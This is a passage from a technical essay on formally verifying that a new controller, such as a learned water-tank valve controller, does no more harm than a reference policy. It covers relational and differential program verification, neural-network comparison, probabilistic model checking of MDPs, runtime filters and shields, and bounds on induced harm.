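Programmers have the same problem whenever they update a program. They often write assertions, which are conditions that should hold at a particular line, and use a checker to look for inputs that violate them. A checker that examines one function at a time also considers inputs that the rest of the program would never supply, so it produces many false alarms. Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, filter these alarms by giving the old and new versions the same input and looking for a case in which the old one can succeed and the new one can fail.

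Lahiri and colleagues use a product like the tank's, except that its variables record success instead of harm. Each version has a variable, ok, that becomes false when an assertion fails, and the verifier checks that ok1 implies ok2 at the end. If the old version can behave in several ways, this check is the strict form of the claim. They add that the lenient form is undecidable even for programs without unbounded loops.

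In one of their examples, two loops read the elements of an array. The old loop runs up to and including position MAX, while the new one stops just before it. Proving that the new loop is safe by itself would require knowing which positions are valid, but proving that it is safe whenever the old one is safe requires knowing only that the two counters stay equal and that ok1 implies ok2.

To find such invariants, their tool proposes simple relations between each pair of matching variables, such as "equal" or "at most", and discards the ones it can't prove. On seven small programs, most of them fixes for memory errors in open-source software, the researchers proved that the corrected version accessed no memory that the faulty one hadn't. Six of the proofs were automatic, and one needed an invariant written by hand. In a fix to the mail program Sendmail, the new version sometimes reset a counter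 to zero, so its counter could differ from the old one. The relation "new counter ≤ old counter" was still enough for the proof, as with the levels in the tank.

In a larger experiment, they looked for null-pointer errors in 127 versions of seven programs, with bugs that other researchers had inserted. Checking each new version alone gave warnings for 110 of them, while comparing it with the old version gave warnings for 50. The researchers confirmed two warnings as real errors caused by the change. The comparison looks only for errors that the change introduced, so some of the warnings it removed could have pointed to real bugs in both versions. The tool also checked only two passes through each loop, so it could miss errors that appear later.

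Using the old version can also reduce the amount of code to check. *Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions* (Jakobs and Pollandt, 2023) describes a method that finds which paths through the new program might contain a new failure and restricts the verifier to those. In the paper's example, a programmer removes a wrong minus sign from the first line of a program. When the input is positive, a later line overwrites the result, so the verifier can skip that path.

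### Ranking the four tank policies

Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2016) order programs by this kind of comparison in *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements*. They define a program's competence domain as the set of inputs on which it meets its specification. A deterministic program is at least as correct as another if its competence domain contains the other's. If the specification is "no harm", the every-run claim is that the controller is at least as correct as the policy it is compared with.

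| Policy | Scenarios without harm |
|---|---|
| Valve left alone | calm, voltage dip, heat load |
| Old controller | calm, slow rise, voltage dip, heat load |
| New controller | calm, slow rise, heat load |
| Full shutdown | calm, slow rise, surge, voltage dip |

The old controller's set includes the untouched valve's set and the new controller's set. These are the only cases where one policy's set includes another's, so the every-run claim holds for only two of the twelve ways to compare one policy with a different one.

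The ordering is transitive, so if B is at least as correct as A, and C is at least as correct as B, then C is at least as correct as A. If a site requires each new system to satisfy the every-run claim against the one it replaces, every system will be at least as correct as all the earlier ones. A bound on induced harm doesn't give this guarantee.

A passing result holds only for the specification the verifier used. Diallo and colleagues prove that one program is more correct than another under every specification only if it refines the other. For a deterministic program, this means giving the same result on every input where the other finishes. A controller would therefore have to behave exactly like the reference to do no more harm than it on every run, under every possible definition of harm.

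The ordering also affects how to read test results. In *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016), Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili recommend counting the tests on which both programs succeed separately from the tests on which the old one fails, since a new program can pass simply because the old one fails on most of the tests.

### Regression verification with contracts

Regression verification, which checks that a change to a program hasn't broken anything, usually requires more than an absence of new failures. Under full equivalence, the two versions must finish on the same inputs with the same outputs. Partial equivalence requires this only where the old version finishes, and conditional equivalence only where the old version finishes and behaves correctly. Even conditional equivalence is too strict if the valve position counts as an output, because the controller then couldn't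 move the valve on a day when leaving it alone would have been safe. If the only output is whether harm occurred, conditional equivalence becomes the every-run claim.

The work by Charalambous and colleagues, from July 2026, concerns programs too large for a verifier to expand every function. They replace a function with a contract, which states what the function requires, what its output satisfies and which variables it may change. In their example, a function should make a box narrower and shorter, but the old version forgets the height. The rest of the program uses only the width, so the contract specifies that the width shrinks by 2 and leaves the height open. The verifier then checks two things:

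- Every output of the old function satisfies the contract.
- Every output that the contract allows agrees with the new function's output on the width.

The old function's real output is one that the contract allows, so it must also agree with the new function's output. Only the old function needs a contract. A loose contract can't make a false claim pass, just as a vague model of the reference can't under the strict claim.

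A large language model writes the contracts, and the verifier rejects any that the old function doesn't satisfy. The researchers tested the method on 272 pairs of small C programs to see whether it ever approves a pair that really differs. They first ran it without contracts, then retried the pairs it couldn't decide using contracts from three language models.

| | Pairs decided | Correct | False alarms | Missed differences |
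|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| With contracts | 102 to 106 | 63 to 67 | 38 to 40 | 0 or 1 |

Some of the false alarms were counted as false only because the benchmark was wrong: it labelled at least nine pairs as equivalent when they weren't. The one difference the tool missed arises only on inputs for which the old program never finishes, which conditional equivalence ignores. The tool's approvals are therefore fairly trustworthy, but it left most pairs undecided without contracts and more than 60% undecided with them. The contracts also produced more false alarms than correct answers on the extra pairs.

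Neither this method nor differential assertion checking covers a new version that hangs where the old one finished. This gap is serious for a controller because a program that stops responding leaves the valve wherever it was. The engineer must either prove separately that each control cycle finishes on time or include the frozen valve in the model.

### Systems that fall out of step

If the new controller acts every 30 seconds and the reference every minute, pairing their steps one by one would first compare the controller's tank after 30 seconds with the reference's tank after a minute. The product should let the controller take two steps for each step of the reference. A system that stays still while the other moves is said to stutter.

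Naumann describes a general product with three conditions, which can depend on the current state and determine whether the left side moves, the right side moves or both do. One of his examples compares a program that computes factorials with one that computes powers of two. The factorial program does useful work on every second pass through its loop, and the other on every third. If each program makes its idle passes alone and its useful passes together with the other, a simple invariant holds. The same approach suits a controller that acts only when a reading changes.

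A poor alignment usually only makes the proof harder, but it can hide a violation if the product leaves out some pairs of runs. For example, if both sides must always move together, the product stops as soon as either one does. If the reference program shuts down at noon and the controller floods the site at three, the product never reaches the flood. To prevent this, the product must let one side continue after the other stops.

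The alignment must also give both systems the same environment. Rain, for example, falls at a certain time of day, however many steps each program has taken. If one system runs ahead, the product has to store the inputs that system has read until the other catches up. A long gap takes a lot of memory, so it is best to align controllers by the clock whenever possible. Another option is the logic HyperATL∗, which allows for different speeds in the formula instead of the product.

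### How much the search costs

If both models have finitely many states, a verifier can check the product by visiting every reachable pair of states. Two models with 1,000 states each give at most a million pairs. This search is enough to check the every-run claim, because its formula uses "for every" for both runs. For a fixed formula of this kind, the checking time grows polynomially with the size of the models.

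A good alignment can make many pairs unreachable. If each tank level is a whole number from 0 to 100, there are 10,201 pairs. For the two controllers that open their valves at 60 and 70 litres, the levels are always equal or 30 apart, so at most 172 of those pairs can occur.

The size of the models is often the bigger problem, because each additional on/off variable doubles the number of states. A controller and its surroundings with 30 such variables have about a billion states, and a product of two such systems can have about 10¹⁸. Verifiers often use formulas that describe many states at once instead of listing each state, but this doesn't always work.

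The lenient claim, in which "for every run" is followed by "there is a run", is much harder to check. The verifier can't choose one run of the reference in advance, because the right choice may depend on later inputs. It can instead track every state the reference might be in, but a model with 1,000 states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of states. Combining these with the controller's 1,000 states gives about 10³⁰⁴ combinations. For a fixed formula of this form, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the system, and every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

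The game method described earlier takes less computation, but it can fail to prove a true claim because the player who chooses the reference's run doesn't know the future. If the engineer instead makes the source of the uncertainty part of the exogenous input, the ordinary product works again.

### Continuous motion

A moving car has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so a verifier can't check them one by one. In *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic*, Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues (2019) extend a logic for proving facts about differential equations so that it can compare two moving systems. An industrial partner had brought them problems such as proving that braking earlier in an emergency leads to a slower collision.

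The main example has two cars that start at the same point and drive towards a wall one unit away. One accelerates at 1 and the other at 2. The second car accelerates more at every moment, which suggests that it hits the wall faster, but it also arrives sooner, so it has less time to gain speed.

This can matter, for example, if both cars accelerate at 10 after the first second. The second car reaches the wall after exactly one second, at speed 2. The first car is then halfway there, at speed 1, and it later hits the wall at speed √11, or about 3.3. The second car never accelerates less than the first, yet it has the gentler collision.

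The solution is to compare the cars when they are at the same place. Let v be the speed of the first car and V the speed of the second, and slow the second car's clock by the factor v/V. On this stretched clock both positions change at the rate v, so the cars stay side by side. In the original example, with accelerations of 1 and 2, the squares of their speeds change at the rates

(v²)′ = 2v · 1 = 2v and (V²)′ = 2V · 2 · (v/V) = 4v.

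If the cars begin at the same speed, V² is therefore never below v², so the second car is at least as fast as the first at every position, including at the wall. The rule requires both positions to keep increasing, so strictly speaking the cars must already be moving at the start.

In general, the rule requires one quantity from each system, such as position, that always increases, and the two quantities must start equal. The factor for the clock then follows from the differential equations without anyone having to solve them, which matters because many equations have no convenient solution. In another example, two objects slow down in different fluids, and the solutions contain logarithms and exponentials, which the proof tool KeYmaera X can't express. Kolčák and colleagues added their rule to the tool and used it in three case studies from the car industry.

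Such a proof can also reduce testing. If later braking never leads to a gentler collision, engineers only have to test the latest braking that the design allows. But in the wall examples, the car's surroundings don't change with time. If a pedestrian steps into the road at a fixed moment, two cars that are compared at the same place using a stretched clock may have reached it at different times and met different situations. The engineer then has to go back to comparing the cars at the same actual time.

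### Neural controllers

Many learned controllers are neural networks, which turn measurements into actions through layers of weighted sums. Verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output for a whole range of inputs, but bounding two networks separately works poorly for comparing them. Suppose a verifier finds that each of two identical networks releases between 0 and 100 litres. From those bounds alone, the outputs could differ by up to 100 litres, although the real difference is always zero for the same input.

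Differential verification avoids this by following the difference itself through the layers. Let x and y be the values that reach the same layer in the two networks, and W₁ and W₂ the weights there. The difference after the weighted sums is

W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y.

If the networks are identical and receive the same input, both terms are zero in every layer. If the weights differ slightly, the second term is small. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases the difference between two values. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method of this kind by Teuber and colleagues. The method tracks a region of possible values for each network and a third region for the difference. For two identical networks, it proves that the difference is exactly zero, which separate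 bounds on each network don't prove.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that differential methods give tighter bounds when the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights. The paper had to extend VeryDiff, an existing tool, to compare an ordinary network with a version that uses polynomials between its layers. Where the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the inputs into smaller ranges and check each separately. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies this approach, known as branch and bound, to comparisons between networks.

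These methods suit a controller that someone has retrained or compressed. They help much less when a network replaces a hand-written program, because the program has no layers to match against the network's.

A small difference between two actions also doesn't guarantee a small difference in harm. If two networks differ by at most 0.1 litres a minute, their tanks could drift 144 litres apart in a day, which is more than either tank holds. After the first action the networks no longer receive the same readings, so a proof about equal inputs doesn't apply. For the tank, we would need to know that

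a − valve1(a) ≤ b − valve2(b) whenever a ≤ b,

where a and b are the levels in the two tanks. This compares the networks on different inputs, and it concerns the direction of the difference more than its size.

For some references, a few lines of ordinary code can make the network easy to verify. Suppose the controller follows the network's output but never releases less than 10 litres a minute. It then always releases at least as much as the untouched valve, so "level1 ≤ level2" proves that it causes no additional floods, whatever the network outputs.

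## Comparing the probabilities of harm

Checking the total-harm claim often doesn't require a product of the controller and the reference, because each of the claim's two probabilities depends on only one of them. The calculation is harder when the environment has unresolved choices, because both probabilities must then be computed under the same choices.

### When every event has a known probability

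If every event in the environment has a known probability, the controller and its environment form a Markov chain, a model consisting only of states and the probabilities of moving between them. The reference and its environment form a second chain.

Take a version of the tank that runs for a whole rainy season, and look at it once a week. From a normal level, the tank stays normal with probability 0.8, rises to a high level with probability 0.1, and reaches the end of the season with probability 0.1. From a high level, the new controller brings the water back to normal with probability 0.8 and floods the site with probability 0.2. If the valve is left alone, both probabilities are 0.5. Let n and h be the probabilities of a flood before the season ends, starting from a normal and a high level. They satisfy

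new controller: n = 0.8n + 0.1h, h = 0.8n + 0.2

valve left alone: n = 0.8n + 0.1h, h = 0.5n + 0.5.

The first equation gives h = 2n for both systems. Substituting this into the second equation gives n = 1/6 for the controller and n = 1/3 for the untouched valve. The difference is −1/6, so the controller satisfies the total-harm claim from a normal start.

The analyst has to set the probability of a flood after the season ends to zero by hand, because the equation for a state that never changes is x = x, which any number solves. If the season never ended, both tanks would eventually flood with probability 1, so even a much worse controller would pass the comparison. A claim about the total harm from a system that runs for years therefore needs a deadline.

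Larger models work the same way, so two chains with 1,000 states each give two systems of 1,000 equations. Gerlach and colleagues point out that an analyst can still compute each probability separately in an MDP once a scheduler has fixed the choice of actions.

### When the environment has open choices

Now add the factory upstream, whose releases have no known probability. The model becomes an MDP, and the claim has to hold for every scheduler σ:

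P(harm under the controller with σ) ≤ P(harm under the reference with σ).

Ordinary tools for MDPs find the largest or smallest probability of a single event. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that determines whether some scheduler makes a weighted sum of the probabilities of several events exceed, equal or differ from a given number. An analyst can check a claim about every scheduler by searching for one that violates it. The weights also let the analyst check claims such as "at most half the harm of the reference".

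Their first example is a trick of John von Neumann's for getting fair coin flips from a biased coin. Flip twice. If the results differ, return the first one, and otherwise start again. With a fixed bias, 0 then 1 is exactly as likely as 1 then 0. But suppose the bias can change before every flip, with the probability of a 0 always between 0.59 and 0.61. Are the two outcomes still about equally likely? The algorithm has four steps:

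1. List every combination of starting state and scheduler in the claim. The coin has one starting state and one scheduler, so there is one pair.
2. Copy the model so that each state also records which targets the run has already visited. This is the goal unfolding. The first visit to a target earns a reward equal to its weight, here +1 for "0 then 1" and −1 for "1 then 0". The expected reward is then the difference between the two probabilities.
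3. Find the largest and smallest expected reward for each pair, by linear programming or by repeated approximation.
4. Add up the results for all pairs and compare the total with the number in the claim.

For the coin, the reward is largest if the first flip gives 0 with probability 0.61 and the second with probability 0.59. A round then ends in "0 then 1" with probability 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.2501 and in "1 then 0" with probability 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.2301. Any other round starts again, so the difference over the whole process is

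(0.2501 − 0.2301) / (0.2501 + 0.2301) ≈ 0.042.

By symmetry the smallest value is about −0.042, so the probabilities of the two outcomes never differ by more than 0.05. In a version of the trick that uses 20 flips per round, they can differ by more than 0.1.

A scheduler can also produce any difference between the two extremes by tossing a suitably weighted coin at the start to choose between the maximising and minimising schedulers. The two extremes are therefore enough to check a claim of exact or approximate equality, and only one of them is needed to check an inequality.

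### What the check costs

The goal unfolding can double the size of the model for each target, and Gerlach and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard. But the running time is polynomial in the size of the model when the number of probabilities is fixed, and the total-harm claim involves only two.

The problem can become harder when the schedulers are simpler. If schedulers may use neither memory nor randomness, deciding whether some scheduler makes two probabilities exactly equal is NP-complete. The proof encodes the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. This difficulty does not arise when schedulers may use both memory and randomness, because they can then mix the two extremes.

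The researchers compared their program with HyperPAYNT and HyperProb, two tools for more general questions, on one laptop core with a one-hour time limit.

| Problem | States | New program | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin trick, 20 flips per round | 383 | under 1 s | under 1 s | over 1 hour |
| Coin trick, 200 flips per round | 39,803 | 3 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Robot avoiding a janitor | 994,803 | 6 s | over 1 hour | not supported |
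| Timing leak in encryption, small | 423 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 3,055 s |
| Timing leak in encryption, larger | 307,175 | 20 s | over 1 hour | out of memory |

The two older tools consider only schedulers without memory or randomness. This restriction doesn't change the answer in the first three rows, but it makes the timing-leak problem different and harder. The new program ran out of time on a coin model with 359,403 states, although it handled a robot model with almost eight million in 48 seconds. It approximates the rewards by default, so it may return no verdict when the two sides of a claim are nearly equal.

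The 2026 extension by Gerlach and colleagues can require several comparisons to hold under the same scheduler. They use it to check whether someone could choose the biases of a coin, again between 0.59 and 0.61, so that a simulated die is nearly fair. One simulation method can keep the probabilities of the six faces within 0.13 of each other, and another only within 0.15. A site could similarly look for one operating procedure that makes both floods and overheating less likely than with the reference. If both comparisons must hold under every scheduler, the analyst can check them one at a time.

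### The controller's worst case against the reference's best

The algorithm can reject a controller that is better than the reference in all conditions if it is applied directly to the two. Suppose the open choice is whether conditions are calm or rough, with the following probabilities of harm.

| Conditions | Controller | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rough | 0.10 | 0.30 |

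The claim has two starting states, one for each system, so the first step produces two pairs. Harm has a reward of +1 for the controller and −1 for the reference. The largest expected reward is 0.10 from the controller's start in rough conditions and −0.05 from the reference's start in calm conditions. These sum to 0.05, which is above zero, so the algorithm reports that the claim is false under some scheduler.

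It is right about the claim as written. In the first lemma of the 2025 paper, Gerlach and colleagues show that a scheduler used from two starting states can be replaced by two separate schedulers. The proof takes any two schedulers σ and σ′ and combines them into one: if the run began with the controller, do what σ would do, and otherwise do what σ′ would do. This is a legitimate scheduler because schedulers may use the whole history, including the first state. "For every scheduler, the controller does no more harm" therefore means

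the largest P(harm) under the controller ≤ the smallest P(harm) under the reference.

For the table, this compares 0.10 with 0.05. The formula allows any environment behaviour for each system, although it appears to give both the same environment strategy.

Other notations have the same problem. In HyperPCTL, a logic for comparing probabilities, an analyst can write a single scheduler for several experiments that run side by side. But *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) defines a scheduler whose initial memory can depend on the starting state, so its behaviour can still differ between the experiments.

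Gerlach and colleagues used seven benchmark mazes to check the claim that a robot is at least as likely to reach its target from one location as from another, whatever rule it follows. They found that the claim fails in all seven mazes if the robot can remember where it started, but holds in four of them if the robot has no memory and makes no random choices.

Forbidding memory doesn't reliably solve the problem for controllers, because the current state usually includes the controller's own variables, which a scheduler can use to distinguish the systems without memory. The ban would also exclude realistic environments, such as a factory that releases water three hours after heavy rain.

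A pass on this strict check is still useful. If the check fails and the environment makes only a few choices, all at the start, the analyst can check each one separately. In the example, 0.02 ≤ 0.05 and 0.10 ≤ 0.30, so the controller passes in calm conditions, in rough conditions and in any mixture that is the same for both systems. Checking each choice becomes impractical if the factory makes a new one every minute.

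### Making the environment choose alike

A product can enforce the same choices without listing them. The engineer

1. puts a copy of each system side by side, as for the every-run claim,
2. adds a flag that goes up when whoever makes the open choices would first observe a difference between the two,
3. allows only identical choices in both copies while the flag is down, and any choices after that,
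4. gives a reward of +1 when the controller's copy first reaches harm and −1 when the reference's copy does, and
5. computes the largest expected reward over all schedulers of the product.

If the result is at most zero, the total-harm claim holds for every rule the environment could follow with both systems. In the calm and rough example, the product allows only calm with calm, which gives −0.03, and rough with rough, which gives −0.20. The larger value is −0.03, so the controller passes.

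A pass means that the controller is no more likely to cause harm than the reference under any rule that determines the environment's next choice from what it has observed so far. Such a rule can be applied separately in each copy. The product allows this because the choices are the same as long as the observations are. Each copy then behaves exactly as it would on its own under that rule, so the expected reward equals the controller's probability of harm minus the reference's. This difference can't exceed the largest expected reward, which is at most zero when the check passes.

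*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduces the logic PHL and a general method of this kind for it, which combines several copies of one MDP under a single scheduler. In one example, a machine can use either a precise sensor or a less precise one that draws less power. The aim is to bound how much the chance of success can fall if the machine sometimes uses the less precise sensor in place of the precise one. Apart from these replacements, the original and modified policies must act alike until their inputs differ. The method's running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

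Some failures are genuine. If the tank's operator may follow any rule for the manual drain, one possible rule catches every slow rise when the valve is left untouched. The difference computed on the product is then 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. A real operator could follow that rule, so the controller should fail a claim about all operators.

### When the product rejects a true claim

The product can also reject a system identical to the reference. Suppose the weather is wet or dry with equal probability, and the factory then decides whether to release water. The site floods only if the weather is wet and the factory releases water. If each copy draws its weather independently, the four combinations of weather are equally likely.

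| Controller's weather | Reference's weather | Worst choice for the comparison | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Wet | the same in both copies | 0 |
| Dry | Dry | any | 0 |
| Wet | Dry | release in the controller's copy | +1 |
| Dry | Wet | hold in the reference's copy | 0 |

The expected reward is 0.25, so the identical system fails. No real factory could cause this, because it would have to release water in wet weather when one system is running but hold it back in the same weather when the other is running.

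Giving both copies the same weather solves this problem. Only the first two rows are then possible, and the identical system passes. Both systems should share the weather anyway, because it is part of the exogenous input.

For the total-harm claim, the copies can share events that are unrelated in reality, because the proof above requires only that each copy has the correct probabilities on its own. Suppose the controller's pump fails with probability 0.03 and the reference's with probability 0.02. If the failures are independent, exactly one pump fails with probability 0.0488. The engineer can instead let both pumps fail together with probability 0.02 and the controller's pump fail alone with probability 0.01. Each pump still fails as often as before, but a pump failure makes the runs diverge in only 1% of cases. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a coupling. Using an invented coupling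 for a claim about induced harm would be a mistake, because induced harm depends on whether the two systems actually fail on the same days.

Sharing doesn't solve every case. Suppose that the gauge always reads normal under the reference, but reads high on half of all days under the controller. The factory sees the gauge and then decides whether to release water. The probabilities of harm are:

| | Factory holds | Factory releases |
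|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Controller, gauge normal | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Controller, gauge high | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The claim is true. If the factory holds when the gauge is normal, both totals are 0.20, and if it releases, the controller's total is 0.40 and the reference's is 0.50. But in the product, the scheduler sees both gauges. When both read normal, it releases in both copies, for a difference of 0. When the controller's gauge reads high, it holds in the reference's copy, for a difference of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The average difference is 0.05, so checking the product wrongly rejects the claim.

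In the reference's copy, the factory has made different decisions on days with the same gauge reading, because its choice depended on the other copy, which doesn't exist in its world. Dimitrova and colleagues therefore treat a pass as proof and a failure as inconclusive. After a failure, they search separately for a real counterexample among schedulers with limited memory and no randomness. If they find none, the claim remains undecided, and the analyst can allow more memory or replace the open choice with a specific model of the factory.

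### Why no algorithm settles every claim

An exact check would have to stop the scheduler from using information that the environment wouldn't have. This restriction makes the problem difficult. Dimitrova and colleagues prove that model checking for PHL is undecidable.

Their proof uses a scheduler that cannot react to what happens in the model. A PHL formula can require this by making all runs under the scheduler have the same sequence of actions. For example, the factory would have to commit to an endless timetable of releases before the first day. Checking the formula then means deciding whether any timetable gives a positive probability that a certain event recurs forever. This is equivalent to a question about machines that read an endless string of symbols and change state at random, which earlier work had proved no algorithm can answer in general. They also prove that claims of the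 form used for shared choices, in which two schedulers must act alike and their probabilities are then compared, are undecidable.

HyperPCTL was first defined for Markov chains, which have no schedulers, so the problem doesn't arise. *HyperPCTL* (2018) includes a model-checking algorithm for them. Ábrahám and colleagues extended the logic to MDPs and proved that model checking is undecidable there too.

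When a formula compares probabilities under one scheduler, it isn't enough to list the schedulers without memory or randomness. Those schedulers are enough for checking a single upper or lower limit, and a finite MDP has only finitely many of them. But suppose the factory can wait or release each day, and we want the probability that it ever releases to be exactly 0.5. If it released each day with the same positive probability, it would be certain to release eventually. It needs to toss a coin on the first day and remember the result.

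Exact equalities don't by themselves make the problem undecidable, since the algorithm of Gerlach and colleagues handles them quickly. It avoids undecidability because it doesn't cover requirements such as "all runs look the same", which both logics can express.

With a deadline, an exact answer always exists in principle because the environment has only finitely many rules that don't involve chance, but there are usually far too many for this to be useful. A factory that chooses between two options every minute for one day has 2¹⁴⁴⁰ possible timetables, or about 10⁴³³, even if it observes nothing. Ábrahám and colleagues make the problem decidable by restricting schedulers to those without memory or randomness, but it is still NP-complete for formulas about whether a single suitable scheduler exists.

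### A test that looks one step ahead

Another approach is to check the controller's actions one at a time, using only a model of the reference. Suppose first that every event in the environment has a known probability. As in the stepwise test described earlier, V(s) is the probability of harm if the reference takes over in state s for good. Let Q(s, a) be the probability of harm if the controller takes action a in s and the reference takes over immediately afterwards:

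Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V is 1 once harm has occurred. The controller passes the one-step test if, in every state s that it can reach, its action a satisfies

Q(s, a) ≤ V(s).

A controller that passes does no more total harm than the reference. To prove this, let pₙ be the probability of harm if the controller acts for the first n steps and the reference acts from then on.

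- If n is zero, the reference acts throughout, so p₀ is the reference's total harm.
- The plans behind pₙ₋₁ and pₙ are the same for n − 1 steps. In the state they have then reached, the first hands over to the reference and the second lets the controller act once more. By the test, this extra action doesn't increase the probability of harm in any state, so it doesn't increase the average either. Therefore pₙ ≤ pₙ₋₁.
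- It follows that pₙ ≤ p₀ for every n.
- The probability that the controller causes harm within n steps is at most pₙ, because pₙ also counts any harm that comes later. It is therefore at most p₀.

This is true for every n, however large, so the controller's total harm is also at most p₀.

In the rainy-season example, the untouched valve gives V = 1/3 at a normal level and 2/3 at a high one. At a high level, one action by the new controller leads to

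0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 ≈ 0.47,

which is below 2/3. At a normal level, the controller's action has the same effect as leaving the valve alone, so Q equals V. The controller passes, and the analyst never had to solve the equations for its own chain. This is useful for a neural network, because the test needs only the action that the network chooses in each state.

The last step of the proof works for harm, because a controller that postpones harm forever does none, but it doesn't work for benefits. Suppose the aim is to finish a repair and the reference would certainly finish it. A controller that postpones the repair by a day loses nothing if the reference takes over tomorrow, so it can pass an equivalent test every day and never finish the repair.

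If each action may raise the probability of harm by up to δ, a run of T steps can raise it by up to Tδ. A controller that acts every second takes 86,400 steps in a day. To keep the added probability of harm below 0.01 over that day, δ has to be below about 0.0000001, so rough estimates of V aren't good enough.

If the environment has open choices, V can be the reference's worst-case probability of harm over all of them. The controller's action must then keep the probability of harm at or below V(s) whatever the environment does next. The same proof shows that the controller's worst case is no worse than the reference's. In the calm and rough example, the worst cases are 0.10 for the controller and 0.30 for the reference. This result is weaker than the total-harm claim, which compares the two under every shared environment strategy, because a controller could pass while doing more harm than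 the reference in calm conditions.

### A filter that falls back on the reference

The one-step test can also run while the controller is working. A filter between the controller and the valve computes Q for each proposed action. If Q is at most V, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it substitutes the reference's action, for which Q equals V. The filtered system therefore always passes the one-step test, so it does no more total harm than the reference, no matter what the controller proposes.

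Suppose a learned controller at a high water level proposes to open the valve halfway. Doing so returns the water to a normal level with probability 0.6 and causes a flood with probability 0.4. Q is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is below 2/3, so the valve opens halfway. If the controller instead proposes to close the valve a little, with a flood probability of 0.7, then Q is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 = 0.8, which is above 2/3, so the filter rejects the proposal and leaves the valve alone.

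The guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the model gives the untouched valve a 0.5 probability of flooding the site from a high level, but the true probability is 0.2. The filter still lets the valve open halfway, because it compares that action with the exaggerated risk. If the controller always opens the valve halfway, total harm from a normal start is 2/7 (about 0.29), compared with a true value of 1/6 (about 0.17) for the reference. Overstating the reference's harm is therefore the dangerous error, because it makes the filter too lenient.

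The filter also has to keep working when the controller fails. If it ran on the same computer and restarted at the same moment as the controller, it would be no help during the tank's voltage dip. It also needs measurements of the whole state. If V depends on whether the cooled machine is running hot, the filter needs a temperature reading as well as the water level.

A filter can block good plans as well as bad ones. It would stop the third tank controller from making its first move, closing the valve to build up a reserve of water, and total harm may then be as high as 0.3 instead of 0.1.

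A more flexible filter lets earlier reductions in risk offset later increases. Whenever the controller takes an action with Q below V, the filter adds the difference to a running total. A later action's Q may then exceed V by up to that total, and the filter subtracts any excess. In the rainy-season example, opening the valve at a high level adds about 0.2. Total harm still can't exceed the reference's, because the increases on any run never add up to more than the earlier reductions. This filter wouldn't help the third controller, which needs to take its risk before it makes any reductions.

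### Shields and policy improvement

Probabilistic shields are similar programs that block risky actions, but they usually need no reference policy. For each action, a typical shield computes the probability of harm assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. It then blocks actions whose risk is above a fixed threshold, or more than a set multiple of the safest action's risk.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 0.05, and the controller repeatedly chooses one that has a 0.01 chance of an immediate flood and is otherwise harmless. After 100 such actions, the probability of a flood is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the reference policy never causes a flood, the filter would block the first of these actions.

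If the shield allows only the safest actions, it becomes a special case of the filter, with the safest possible policy as the reference. The one-step test then shows that no policy would cause less total harm. But the safest policy might be to shut down the installation, and operators who need to keep it running may prefer to match the old controller. A shield with some tolerance makes sense when no reference is good enough to copy and the number of risky actions is small.

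Safe policy improvement uses the same comparison to design a better policy in advance. When the model is known, the designer computes V for the existing policy, finds the actions that pass the one-step test in each state, and chooses among them by some other measure, such as how much cooling water they supply. The new policy does no more total harm than the existing one. A designer who cares only about harm would choose the action with the lowest Q in each state and repeat the process with the new policy as the reference. If the model has a deadline, the repetition ends with the least total harm any policy can achieve.

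Each improvement also makes the next test stricter. Once the new tank controller is the reference, V falls from 1/3 to 1/6 at a normal level and from 2/3 to 1/3 at a high one. Opening the valve halfway now gives Q = 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 = 0.5. This action passed when the reference was leaving the valve untouched, but it fails against the new controller.

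## Estimating how often the controller harms where the reference would not

If a site switches back and forth between two controllers for long enough, its operators learn how often each one causes harm. That is enough to test the total-harm claim, but it may not be enough to test a limit on induced harm, which depends on whether the two controllers would fail on the same days. Only one of them operates the valve on any given day, so the operators can't observe both outcomes for that day.

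Suppose that at each of two sites, the new controller floods the tank on 8% of days and an untouched valve would flood it on 30%. At the first site, the controller floods the tank only on days when the untouched valve would have too, so its induced harm is zero. At the second, it floods the tank only on days when the untouched valve would not have, so its induced harm is 0.08. The flood rates are the same at both sites, so an analyst can't use them to tell the sites apart, however long the records. That requires the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each combination of outcomes under the two policies.

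### What the two totals show

Let p be the probability of harm under the controller, r the probability under the reference, and b the probability that both cause harm on the same exogenous input. Then

induced harm = p − b.

The overlap b can't be larger than p or r. It also can't be smaller than p + r − 1, because the probability that at least one of the two causes harm is p + r − b, which can't exceed 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible overlaps into the formula gives

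max(0, p − r) ≤ induced harm ≤ min(p, 1 − r).

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. Every value between them is consistent with the two totals, so the totals alone can't narrow the range. For the tank's new controller, p is 0.08.

| Reference | r | Lower bound | Upper bound | True induced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
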